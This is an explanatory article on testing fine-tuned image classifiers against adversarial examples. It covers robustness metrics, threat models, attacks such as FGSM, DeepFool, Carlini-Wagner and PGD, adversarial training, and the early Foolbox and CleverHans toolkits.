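# Adversarial robustness testing of fine-tuned vision models with Foolbox and similar toolkits

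## What an adversarial robustness test measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. For image classifiers, the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an image altered so that the model misclassifies it. A robustness test runs an attack, which is a program that searches for such alterations, and counts how many of the images the model got right it still classifies correctly. Toolkits such as Foolbox provide ready-made attacks. Many of the models tested this way are fine-tuned, meaning that a developer took a network trained on a large general collection of images and adapted it to a narrower task.

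Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) ran such a test in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*. They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and retrained its last layer on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as ships, cats and trucks. The retrained model classified 90.49% of unaltered test images correctly. When they attacked it by changing each colour value by at most 5 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, accuracy fell to 0.01%. The customary limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 steps, written ε = 8/255. Any alteration within 5 steps is also within 8, so this model could score no higher at that limit.

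### How an attack finds the change

For each image, a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the prediction is. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 95% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

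Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, the millions of adjustable numbers inside the network. This gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and the training program shifts the weights so that the loss goes down. An attack turns the procedure around. It freezes the weights, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and shifts the pixels so that the loss goes up. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, write the underlying approximation as

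L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(x, y),

where x is the image, y its true label, δ the change and ∇ₓL the input gradient. To first order, the gradient tells the attacker which way to push every colour value at once.

An attack succeeds when it moves the image across a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the largest logit. For ordinary networks, this boundary is very close to the image. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes repeated small steps along the gradient and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Each step moved a colour value by 1/255, and the median image crossed the boundary after three steps.

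An adversarial test searches for changes that cause errors because random noise is unlikely to find them. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) describes a pre-trained network that became notably more resistant to Gaussian noise after fine-tuning on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but was still highly vulnerable to adversarial changes. Random sampling is also likely to miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

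### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Pre-training produces the backbone, a network that has learned general visual features from a large dataset. A developer then replaces the final classification layer with a new one for the task and continues training on the task's images, which may be few. Fine-tuning methods differ mainly in how much of the network they update.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Linear probing, at the other extreme, freezes the backbone and trains only the new last layer, as Shafahi and colleagues did. For a ResNet-50 with ten classes, that layer has about 20,000 weights, while the backbone has more than 23 million.

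A family of parameter-efficient methods lies between the two. Most of them keep the pre-trained weights fixed and train a small number of added parameters. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) describes them with one expression, W₀x + ΔWx, where W₀ is a frozen weight matrix and ΔW is the trained update. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) builds ΔW as the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix in a mid-sized vision transformer, a rank-8 LoRA update trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Adapters are small modules between the existing layers that compress the signal, apply a non-linear function and expand it again. Compacter is a version of adapters with fewer parameters. (IA)³ learns factors that rescale the network's internal signals. BitFit adds no parameters and trains only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its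 output. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) also covers visual prompt tuning, which feeds extra trainable vectors into each layer of a transformer.

A gradient-based attack treats a fine-tuned model as one network. It computes the input gradient from the new last layer back through the whole backbone to the pixels, whether or not fine-tuning changed the backbone's weights.

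### Measuring the size of a change

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Under ε = 8/255, the attacker may change all of them at once, each by up to 8 in either direction, which is about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

This budget uses the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest single change. Three other norms are in common use, and which of two alterations counts as larger can depend on the norm. The table compares two alterations of a CIFAR-10 image, with colour values rescaled to the range 0 to 1.

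| Norm | What it measures | All 3,072 values move by 8/255 | One value goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of altered values | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |

By the first three norms the single altered value is the smaller change. By ℓ∞ it is 32 times too large for the budget.

A budget also needs a pixel scale, which can be ambiguous for fine-tuned models. ImageNet networks usually expect normalised inputs, with each colour value shifted and then divided by roughly 0.225. A budget of 8/255 applied after that step is equivalent to about 2/255 on the original pixel scale. Developers also often enlarge 32 × 32 images to 224 × 224 to suit the backbone, and an attacker who works on the enlarged image controls 150,528 values instead of 3,072. Hua and colleagues avoid both ambiguities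 by building the resizing and normalisation into the model, reasoning that a real attacker has no access to the processed image. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) likewise states all its budgets in raw image space.

### The basic metrics

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share that it still classifies correctly under every possible change within ε. No attack can check all of these changes.

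Attack success rate instead measures the share of images that an attack causes a model to misclassify. Papers disagree on the denominator. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly before the attack and 20 after it. Among the images it originally got right, the success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, divide by the whole test set and include images that the model misclassified before the attack, which would give 80 out of 100, or 80%. Doldo and colleagues consider an adversarial example meaningful only if the model classified the original correctly. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers success rate to robust accuracy because low clean accuracy reduces robust accuracy however well the model resists attack. The paper notes that the two measures are exact complements for a model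 with 100% clean accuracy.

The remaining metric does not use a fixed budget. It is based on an image's minimum perturbation, which is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, or its distance to the nearest decision boundary. Rauber and colleagues define a model's robustness as the average of this distance over many images. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose minimum perturbation exceeds ε, and computing that share for every ε gives a robustness curve.

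### The threat model

A robustness figure means little unless the reader knows what the test assumed about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues call these assumptions the threat model.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted one succeeds only if the model predicts a particular wrong class, such as "truck" for a picture of a cat. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so a model looks at least as robust under a targeted test as under an equally thorough untargeted one.

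An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from complete to very limited. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute exact input gradients. An attacker with less access may see only the model's scores (logits or probabilities) or only the predicted label, and has to learn about the decision boundary by repeatedly submitting altered images. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) adds an attacker who cannot see inside the target model, but trains a substitute on the same data and uses adversarial images made against the substitute to attack the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, following the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A model that truly withstands a white-box attacker also withstands weaker ones, but the reverse does not hold.

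Most of this literature defines an attacker's capability by a norm, which measures the size of a change to the image, and a budget, which limits it. The budget is kept small so that the change cannot alter what the picture shows and the right answer stays the same. Its exact size is a matter of convention. Hua and colleagues use 8/255 for all five datasets in their main comparison, and 4/255 for the three high-resolution ones in a second comparison with a different set of attacks. Li and colleagues test at 1/255, so robust accuracies from the two papers are not directly comparable. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm-bounded attackers are a poor match for real ones, but argue that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

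### Why a failed attack proves so little

A successful attack produces an image that proves the model has a weakness. Anyone can confirm this by checking that the change is within the budget and running the image through the model once to see that it is misclassified. A failed attack has tried some of an enormous number of permitted changes, so it shows only that this attack, with these settings, found nothing. A stronger attack might still find an adversarial example in the same space, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out. Checking every possibility is impractical. According to *RobustBlack*, computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general.

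Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it. Similarly, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the distance an attack returns is always at least as large as the true minimum perturbation.

The slack can be large enough to change which model ranks higher. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for ImageNet models built to resist attack, tested on the same 1,000 images at a budget of 4/255. A wide ResNet kept 48.4% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 42.4% under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. A small transformer kept 46.0% and 43.1%. The ResNet therefore ranks above the transformer under PGD but below it under AutoAttack, though by only seven images. Doldo and colleagues found PGD typically within 1% of the AutoAttack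 figure on ImageNet, but they allow for thousands of steps, which may explain part of the difference.

A weak attack can be far more misleading than that. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, reached 92.4% clean accuracy, and ran PGD with budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. The lowest accuracy they recorded was 23.2%. If 0.5 refers to colour values between 0 and 1, an attacker could turn every image the same flat grey. The model would then give the same answer for all ten thousand test images and be correct on at most a tenth of them. If 0.5 refers to normalised values, it is roughly 30/255, about six times the budget that reduced the accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' similar model to 0.01%. On either reading, the 23.2% most likely reflects a failing attack.

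A low robust accuracy is much better evidence of vulnerability than a high one is of robustness, because an attack gives only an upper bound on the true value. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) ran PGD at 8/255 on 100 CIFAR-10 images and measured 0% robust accuracy for a standard network and 48% for one trained on adversarial examples. No stronger attack could lower the 0% for those images, but one might lower the 48%. With only 100 images, the 48% also has a sampling error of about ten points either way.

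Certified robustness is the share of test images for which a mathematical proof shows that no change within ε can alter a correct prediction. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) explains that this share is a lower bound on robust accuracy. According to Doldo and colleagues, the proofs take a lot of computation, and even a certified model still needs testing by attack in case its implementation contains errors.

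## 2013 to 2017: attacks that follow the model's gradient

### The first search

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to see could alter an image classifier's answer. The same altered image often fooled several networks, even ones with different architectures or training images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note that simple linear classifiers were vulnerable too, so depth could not be the whole cause.

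Szegedy and colleagues used a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write their problem as

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² subject to C(x′) = t and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1,

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, C(x′) the predicted class and t the wrong class that the attacker wants. The last condition keeps every colour value valid. The condition C(x′) = t is hard for an optimiser, because the predicted class jumps from one label to another and gives no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

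minimise c · ‖x′ − x‖₂² + loss_t(x′).

Here loss_t is a loss that falls as the model becomes more confident in class t, typically cross-entropy. The constant c sets the penalty for moving away from the original. They solved the problem for several values of c and kept the closest image that the model classified as t. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing.

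The search was accurate but slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that it took more than 50 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on a laptop, which made it impractical for generating millions of adversarial examples.

Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to extreme non-linearity. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes one such explanation, in which adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the input space, scattered among ordinary images like rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that such pockets could not account for transfer. If each network had its own erratic pockets, separately trained networks should not misclassify the same image, let alone give it the same wrong label.

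### The linear explanation, by hand

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. For example, a linear classifier with two classes computes a score w · x + b and picks one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. Take w = (3, −4), b = 0 and an image of two values, x = (1, 0.5). The score is 3 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 1, and an attacker has to bring it below zero to change the class.

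Lowering the first value by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 reduces it by 0.4. The smallest combined change that lowers the score by a given amount depends on the norm used to measure the change.

| Norm to minimise | Cheapest change to x | Its ℓ1 size | Its ℓ2 size | Its ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, +0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.12, +0.16) | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
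| ℓ∞ | (−1/7, +1/7) | 0.286 | 0.202 | 0.143 |

Under ℓ1, the attacker changes only the value with the largest absolute weight. Under ℓ2, the changes are proportional to the weights. Under ℓ∞, every value moves by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its weight. The minimum distances are, respectively, the score divided by 4 (the largest absolute weight), by 5 (the Euclidean length of w) and by 7 (the sum of the absolute weights).

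Images are especially vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks because small changes to many values add up. If each of n values moves by ε in the harmful direction, and the weights have a mean absolute size m, the score shifts by ε · m · n, so the shift grows with image size even when ε stays the same. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 values. With a mean absolute weight of 0.001, moving each value by 1/255 shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.59. With the same mean weight, the shift for a 3,072-value CIFAR-10 image would be 0.012. At 8/255, the shift for the larger image is 4.7, enough to overturn a two-class prediction made with 99% probability.

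Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. Suppose every weight is 0.001 in absolute size and each input value moves up or down by 1/255 at random. Most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.0015, nearly 400 times less than if every change moved the score in the same direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that real networks resemble this toy model. When they moved an image along the direction given by the gradient, the network's wrong answers persisted over a wide stretch, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. They also found that when a deep network and a shallow linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, the linear classifier chose the deep network's class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, whose response fades with distance from a central point,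 the figure was 54.3%.

The strict version of the linearity theory has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network switches between linear pieces along a line through the input space, and found more switches in the adversarial direction than in a random one. A network is therefore not simply linear between an image and its adversarial example. But the attack only needs the gradient's signs to stay mostly right for the length of the step. A later account, which *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* also covers, attributes adversarial examples to features that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse.

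### The fast gradient sign method

The practical yield of the linear view was an attack that costs one gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss L as linear around the image and finds the worst change within an ℓ∞ budget. In that approximation each colour value adds its own term to the loss, and the best choice for each is to move by the full ε in the direction of its gradient:

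x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

FGSM is a fixed-budget attack, which looks for any misclassification within ε rather than the smallest change that causes one. For logistic regression, a linear two-class model, the formula gives the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of small digit images. FGSM at ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks the formula is only an approximation, but the attack still made one misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits at the same ε.

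FGSM's weakness is that it uses its whole budget in one step, based on the gradient at the starting point. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a standard pre-trained network. Accuracy fell by half at the smallest budgets, then barely changed up to 32/255. It approached zero only near 128/255, where people cannot recognise the images either. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a good attack should keep lowering accuracy as the budget grows. FGSM gains little because it always moves to the edge of the permitted range, often past the region where its gradient was informative.

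Papers that tested only with FGSM could report impossible results. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites one that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a perturbation limit large enough to turn every image flat grey.

### DeepFool: measuring the distance to the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted an estimate of the minimum perturbation that was nearly as accurate as the L-BFGS search and far cheaper. Their attack, DeepFool, applies the ℓ2 solution of the linear example again and again. For a two-class model with score f, it replaces f by its linear approximation at the current point xᵢ and moves straight to where that approximation equals zero:

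xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂² · ∇f(xᵢ).

For the toy classifier, one step lands on (0.88, 0.66), where the score is exactly zero. A network's boundary curves, so the first step misses, and DeepFool computes a new gradient and takes another step until the label changes. It then increases the total change by 2% to land on the far side of the boundary. DeepFool is a form of Newton's method, the standard way to find where a function equals zero.

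When a model has many classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class's boundary and steps towards the nearest one. It estimates each distance by dividing the gap between the rival class's logit and the current class's logit by the length of the gap's gradient. Each iteration needs a gradient for every class considered, but the search usually finishes in fewer than three iterations.

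On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, L-BFGS more than 50 and FGSM 0.18. The size comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because the experimenters ran it with a single ε large enough to fool 90% of the images and measured the changes in ℓ2, which FGSM does not optimise. In a second comparison using ℓ∞, the norm FGSM was designed for, its changes were still three times as large as DeepFool's.

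The same paper contains an early warning about weak tests of fine-tuned models. The researchers continued training the CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM overestimated the improvement and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

DeepFool is greedy, however. At each step it moves toward the decision boundary it estimates to be nearest to the current point, so it is not guaranteed to find the closest adversarial example.

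### Iterative FGSM: many small steps within a budget

Kurakin and colleagues repaired FGSM without changing its goal. Their basic iterative method, or iterative FGSM, takes small signed steps and computes a new gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))).

The clip operation moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range of 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. The original experiments used a step size α of 1 and 10 steps for a budget ε of 8. Because the attack recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curved loss surface that a single long step would overshoot.

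They also tried a targeted version, which lowers the loss for the class that the model considers least likely. A second paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), applied both versions to a standard Inception v3 with a clean accuracy of about 78%. At a budget of 8/255, one step towards the least likely class reduced accuracy to 27.2%, and the iterative version reduced it to 1.8%. The untargeted version, which raises the loss of the true class, reduced it only to 26.4%. This higher figure reflects a failure of the attack, because the iterative targeted attack fooled the model on nearly every image within the same budget.

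### Carlini and Wagner: a better objective

By mid-2016, a defence called defensive distillation appeared to stop these attacks. The developer first trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, often 100, before the softmax. The developer then trains a second network of the same design, with the same division, to reproduce the first one's output probabilities, and removes the division when deploying the second network. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence withstood FGSM and an earlier attack that alters selected pixels.

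Defensive distillation's protection was a side effect of numerical rounding. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. When the division is removed after training, the softmax receives huge numbers and returns probabilities very close to 0 and 1. The gradient then rounds to zero in 32-bit precision, which leaves FGSM no direction to follow. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack by shrinking the softmax inputs and making two other minor changes, and obtained the target class on 96.4% of MNIST images.

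Their longer paper asked what an attack should optimise in the first place. The general form is close to that of Szegedy and colleagues:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

except that c now weights the misclassification term f instead of the distance. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f and settled on a margin between logits:

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

Zᵢ is the logit of class i, and t is the target class. Suppose the logits are 5 for "cat", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "ship", and the target is "truck". "Cat" leads "truck" by 3, so f is 3. As the attack closes the gap, f falls to zero and, with κ = 0, goes no lower. Only the distance term is then left to reduce, so the optimiser can shrink the change to the image. With a positive κ, the attack continues until the target leads by that margin, so the model misclassifies the resulting adversarial examples with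 higher confidence.

The attack works much better when its loss uses logits instead of probabilities. In a test on MNIST with random target classes, the logit margin succeeded on every image, while the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded on 44%. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but its changes had an average ℓ2 length of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit margin. The softmax causes the problem. When a model is confident, its probabilities barely respond to a small change in the image, but they respond sharply near the boundary. For one probability-based loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large at the boundary, where the loss outweighs the distance term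 and the optimiser overshoots. Logits change almost linearly along the same path, so one value of c can work throughout.

The right c varies from image to image. If c is too small, leaving the image unchanged minimises the objective and the attack fails, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works by binary search, trying a lower value after a success and a higher one after a failure. They ran 20 rounds of 10,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, or 200,000 gradients per image, although Adam usually came close to its final answer within 1,000 steps. Implementations differ, and the sample call in *Torchattacks* (2020), the paper on a later toolkit, sets c to 1.

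The attack must also keep pixel values within the valid range. Clipping them after every step disturbs optimisers such as Adam, which carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead write each colour value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimise over w without constraints.

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack needed an average change of 0.32 to make Inception v3 misclassify an image, while DeepFool needed 0.91. A tester who relied on DeepFool would have judged the network almost three times as robust. The Carlini and Wagner attack also always succeeded against distilled networks. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average distance for random targets from 0.33 to 0.60, but a change of 0.60 spread evenly over the image moves each value by less than 3/255. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack had little advantage over iterative FGSM and sometimes needed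 slightly larger changes on CIFAR-10, so the small signed steps of iterative FGSM remained the natural tool for that norm.

### Training on adversarial examples

FGSM takes so little compute that it also made adversarial training practical for the first time. In this defence, a network trains on adversarial examples generated as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM images, which they regenerated as the network changed. Its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or higher.

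When Kurakin and colleagues scaled adversarial training to ImageNet, training on one-step attacks gave almost no protection against iterative ones. Their network kept 74.5% accuracy against one-step attacks at 8/255, close to its clean accuracy, but only 3.0% against the iterative least-likely-class attack, barely more than the 1.8% of an undefended network. When they trained on FGSM images that used the true label, accuracy on attacked images rose above accuracy on clean ones. They called this label leaking, which happens because the one-step change is so predictable that the network learns to infer the correct label from it.

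In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained that a network trained against a one-step attack can succeed either by becoming robust or by making the attack weak, and the second is easier. The loss surface develops sharp creases around each image, so the gradient measured there points in a direction that doesn't help the attacker. In the network from Kurakin and colleagues, the average cosine similarity between the changes made by one-step and multi-step attacks was 0.02, against 0.13 in an ordinary Inception v3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Attacks computed on a different, undefended network did more damage than one-step attacks computed on the network itself.

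The sharply curved regions of the loss surface near the input are small, and Tramèr and colleagues found that a short random step before the gradient step is enough to move the input out of them. Their one-step attack with a random start clearly outperformed FGSM at the same total perturbation budget, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

### Projected gradient descent and the min-max problem

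Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into a single formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the network's weights, S for the set of permitted changes, and E for the average over images and labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the change that hurts most. The outer minimum is the developer's: choose weights that keep even that worst loss low. FGSM training also fits the formula, but it solves the inner problem so poorly that the network can exploit the error. A credible defence therefore needed a better inner attack, and Mądry and colleagues chose PGD.

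For an ℓ∞ budget ε, a step size α and colour values between 0 and 1, the algorithm is:

1. **Random start.** Add to each value of x an independent random number between −ε and ε, and clip the result to the range 0 to 1. Call this x⁰.
2. **Signed step.** Compute z = xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)).
3. **Projection onto the ε-ball.** Replace each zᵢ by min(max(zᵢ, xᵢ − ε), xᵢ + ε), where x is the original image.
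4. **Clipping to valid pixels.** Replace each zᵢ by min(max(zᵢ, 0), 1). The result is xᵗ⁺¹.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. For a stronger attack, run the whole procedure again from new random starts and count the image as fooled if any run succeeds.

On the 0 to 255 scale with ε = 8, the attack might start a red value of 120 at 125. With α = 2, two upward steps take it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, even though the budget would allow a larger change, because values are clipped to the scale. For an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens any change whose Euclidean length exceeds ε.

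PGD differs from iterative FGSM mainly in starting from a random point and running until the loss stops rising. The random start moves the attack away from sharp bends in the loss surface around the original image, and using several starts makes the result less dependent on a single unlucky run. The user still has to choose α and the number of steps. APGD, a later attack at the core of AutoAttack, removes this burden by adjusting the step size as it runs.

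Adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights using the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring how those images would change with the weights, provided that the attack found the true maximum of the loss and the loss is smooth. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. For CIFAR-10 they used seven PGD steps, so each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

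The network's size mattered a great deal. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted a single class for every image, although the same networks learned the task well from unaltered images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a residual network with layers ten times the usual width. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. At 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. The last figure, a landmark in 2017, shows what adversarial training first achieved at this budget, but not what later models can do.

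### What surviving PGD meant in 2017

To check whether PGD got stuck in poor solutions, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of images. The end points were far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, yet their losses were almost equal. They conjectured that no attack relying on the gradient of the loss would find much better solutions, and called PGD a universal first-order adversary. If so, a network that withstood PGD should withstand every attack of that kind, which included all the leading ones of the time.

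Their other tests supported the idea. The CIFAR-10 network was 46.8% accurate under PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, slightly higher than the 45.8% under ordinary PGD. Attacks prepared on other networks reduced accuracy less. The team also published its code and invited others to break the models.

The evidence still had gaps. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist where following the gradient would not reach them. In their MNIST results at ε = 0.3, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100, so adding steps and runs still uncovered failures. Most importantly, they had tested the starting points only on networks whose gradients were informative. On a defensively distilled network, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost always rounds to zero, so PGD would hardly move after its random start and the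 network would pass the test despite having no real robustness.

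## 2016 to 2020: Foolbox and the other attack toolkits

### Missing and inconsistent attack code

In 2016, researchers who wanted to test a classifier with a published attack such as FGSM or DeepFool often had to write the attack code from scratch. In their 2017 paper on Foolbox, Rauber and colleagues wrote that code for most published attacks was either unavailable or tied to one deep-learning framework, the software used to build and train a network. They added that when an attack had several implementations, these differed in so many details that their results were not comparable.

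Faulty attack code usually makes a model look more robust than it is. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) give this as the reason for CleverHans, the first attack library, in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. They argue that without standard code, a good score may reflect either a robust model or a poor implementation of the attack. Slips are easy to make, and their own report prints FGSM's formula without the sign function, which turns it into a different attack.

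CleverHans ran on TensorFlow, Google's framework. Version 2.1.0, from 2018, had eleven attacks, including L-BFGS, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and PGD. It also had adversarial training, which averaged the loss on ordinary images with the loss on attacked ones. It supplied no datasets or preprocessing, so users had to prepare their own images and report how they did it.

Papernot and colleagues also wrote that researchers who used the library could be assured that high accuracy meant a robust model. That goes too far, because correct code rules out only one reason an attack can fail. The result in their sample report, 97.9% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3, would be weak evidence of robustness even with flawless code, since networks can resist a one-step attack like FGSM and still fail against an iterative one.

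### How Foolbox divides up an attack

Foolbox was developed at the University of Tübingen and released in 2017. It was the first attack library to support several frameworks, initially TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, Theano, Lasagne and MXNet. Its design separates the parts of an attack so that users can swap them.

A model wrapper lets every attack obtain predictions and gradients in the same way, whatever the framework. A criterion defines success, which by default is any misclassification. A user can instead require a particular wrong class, or require that the original class drop out of the model's top five predictions. A distance measures the change to the image. The 2017 version divided each colour value by the width of the permitted range, so the same change gave the same distance whether the image was stored as 0 to 255 or 0 to 1.

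The attack takes the model, criterion and distance measure, along with an image and its label, and searches for an altered image. It produces an "adversarial" object that holds the best image found, the size of the change and the settings used. According to Foolbox's *Examples* for version 2, the recorded distance is 0 when the model already misclassifies the unaltered image and infinite when the attack fails. A single failure therefore makes the average distance infinite, but the median stays finite as long as the attack fails on fewer than half of the images.

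One wrapper combines the predictions of one network with the gradients of another, so testers can run gradient-based attacks on a model that has no usable gradients.

### Tuning towards the smallest change

Rauber and colleagues considered the minimum perturbation the most comparable measure of robustness and built Foolbox's early attacks around it. Even FGSM, originally a fixed-budget attack, became a minimum-norm one. It computed the gradient once, then searched for the smallest ε at which a step along the gradient's signs changed the model's prediction.

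For iterative attacks, Foolbox's older documentation, *Gradient-based attacks*, describes a binary search that adjusts ε and the step size together, keeping their ratio fixed, with 20 rounds by default. If PGD succeeded with ε = 0.3 and a step size of 0.01, for example, the search might next try 0.15 and 0.005. This works well when an attack that succeeds at one ε also succeeds at every larger one, which PGD does not guarantee. More complex attacks tuned only some of their settings, to save computation.

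Any single attack can get stuck, so Rauber and colleagues advised running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest successful change to each image.

### What to report, and which versions to compare

Rauber and colleagues ask users to report the Foolbox version, the input images, the attacks, any settings that differ from the defaults, the criterion and the distance measure. The list has no ε because the early attacks measured a minimum distance. Reports of fixed-budget tests also need ε and its pixel scale, and for a fine-tuned model it is just as important to report the preprocessing.

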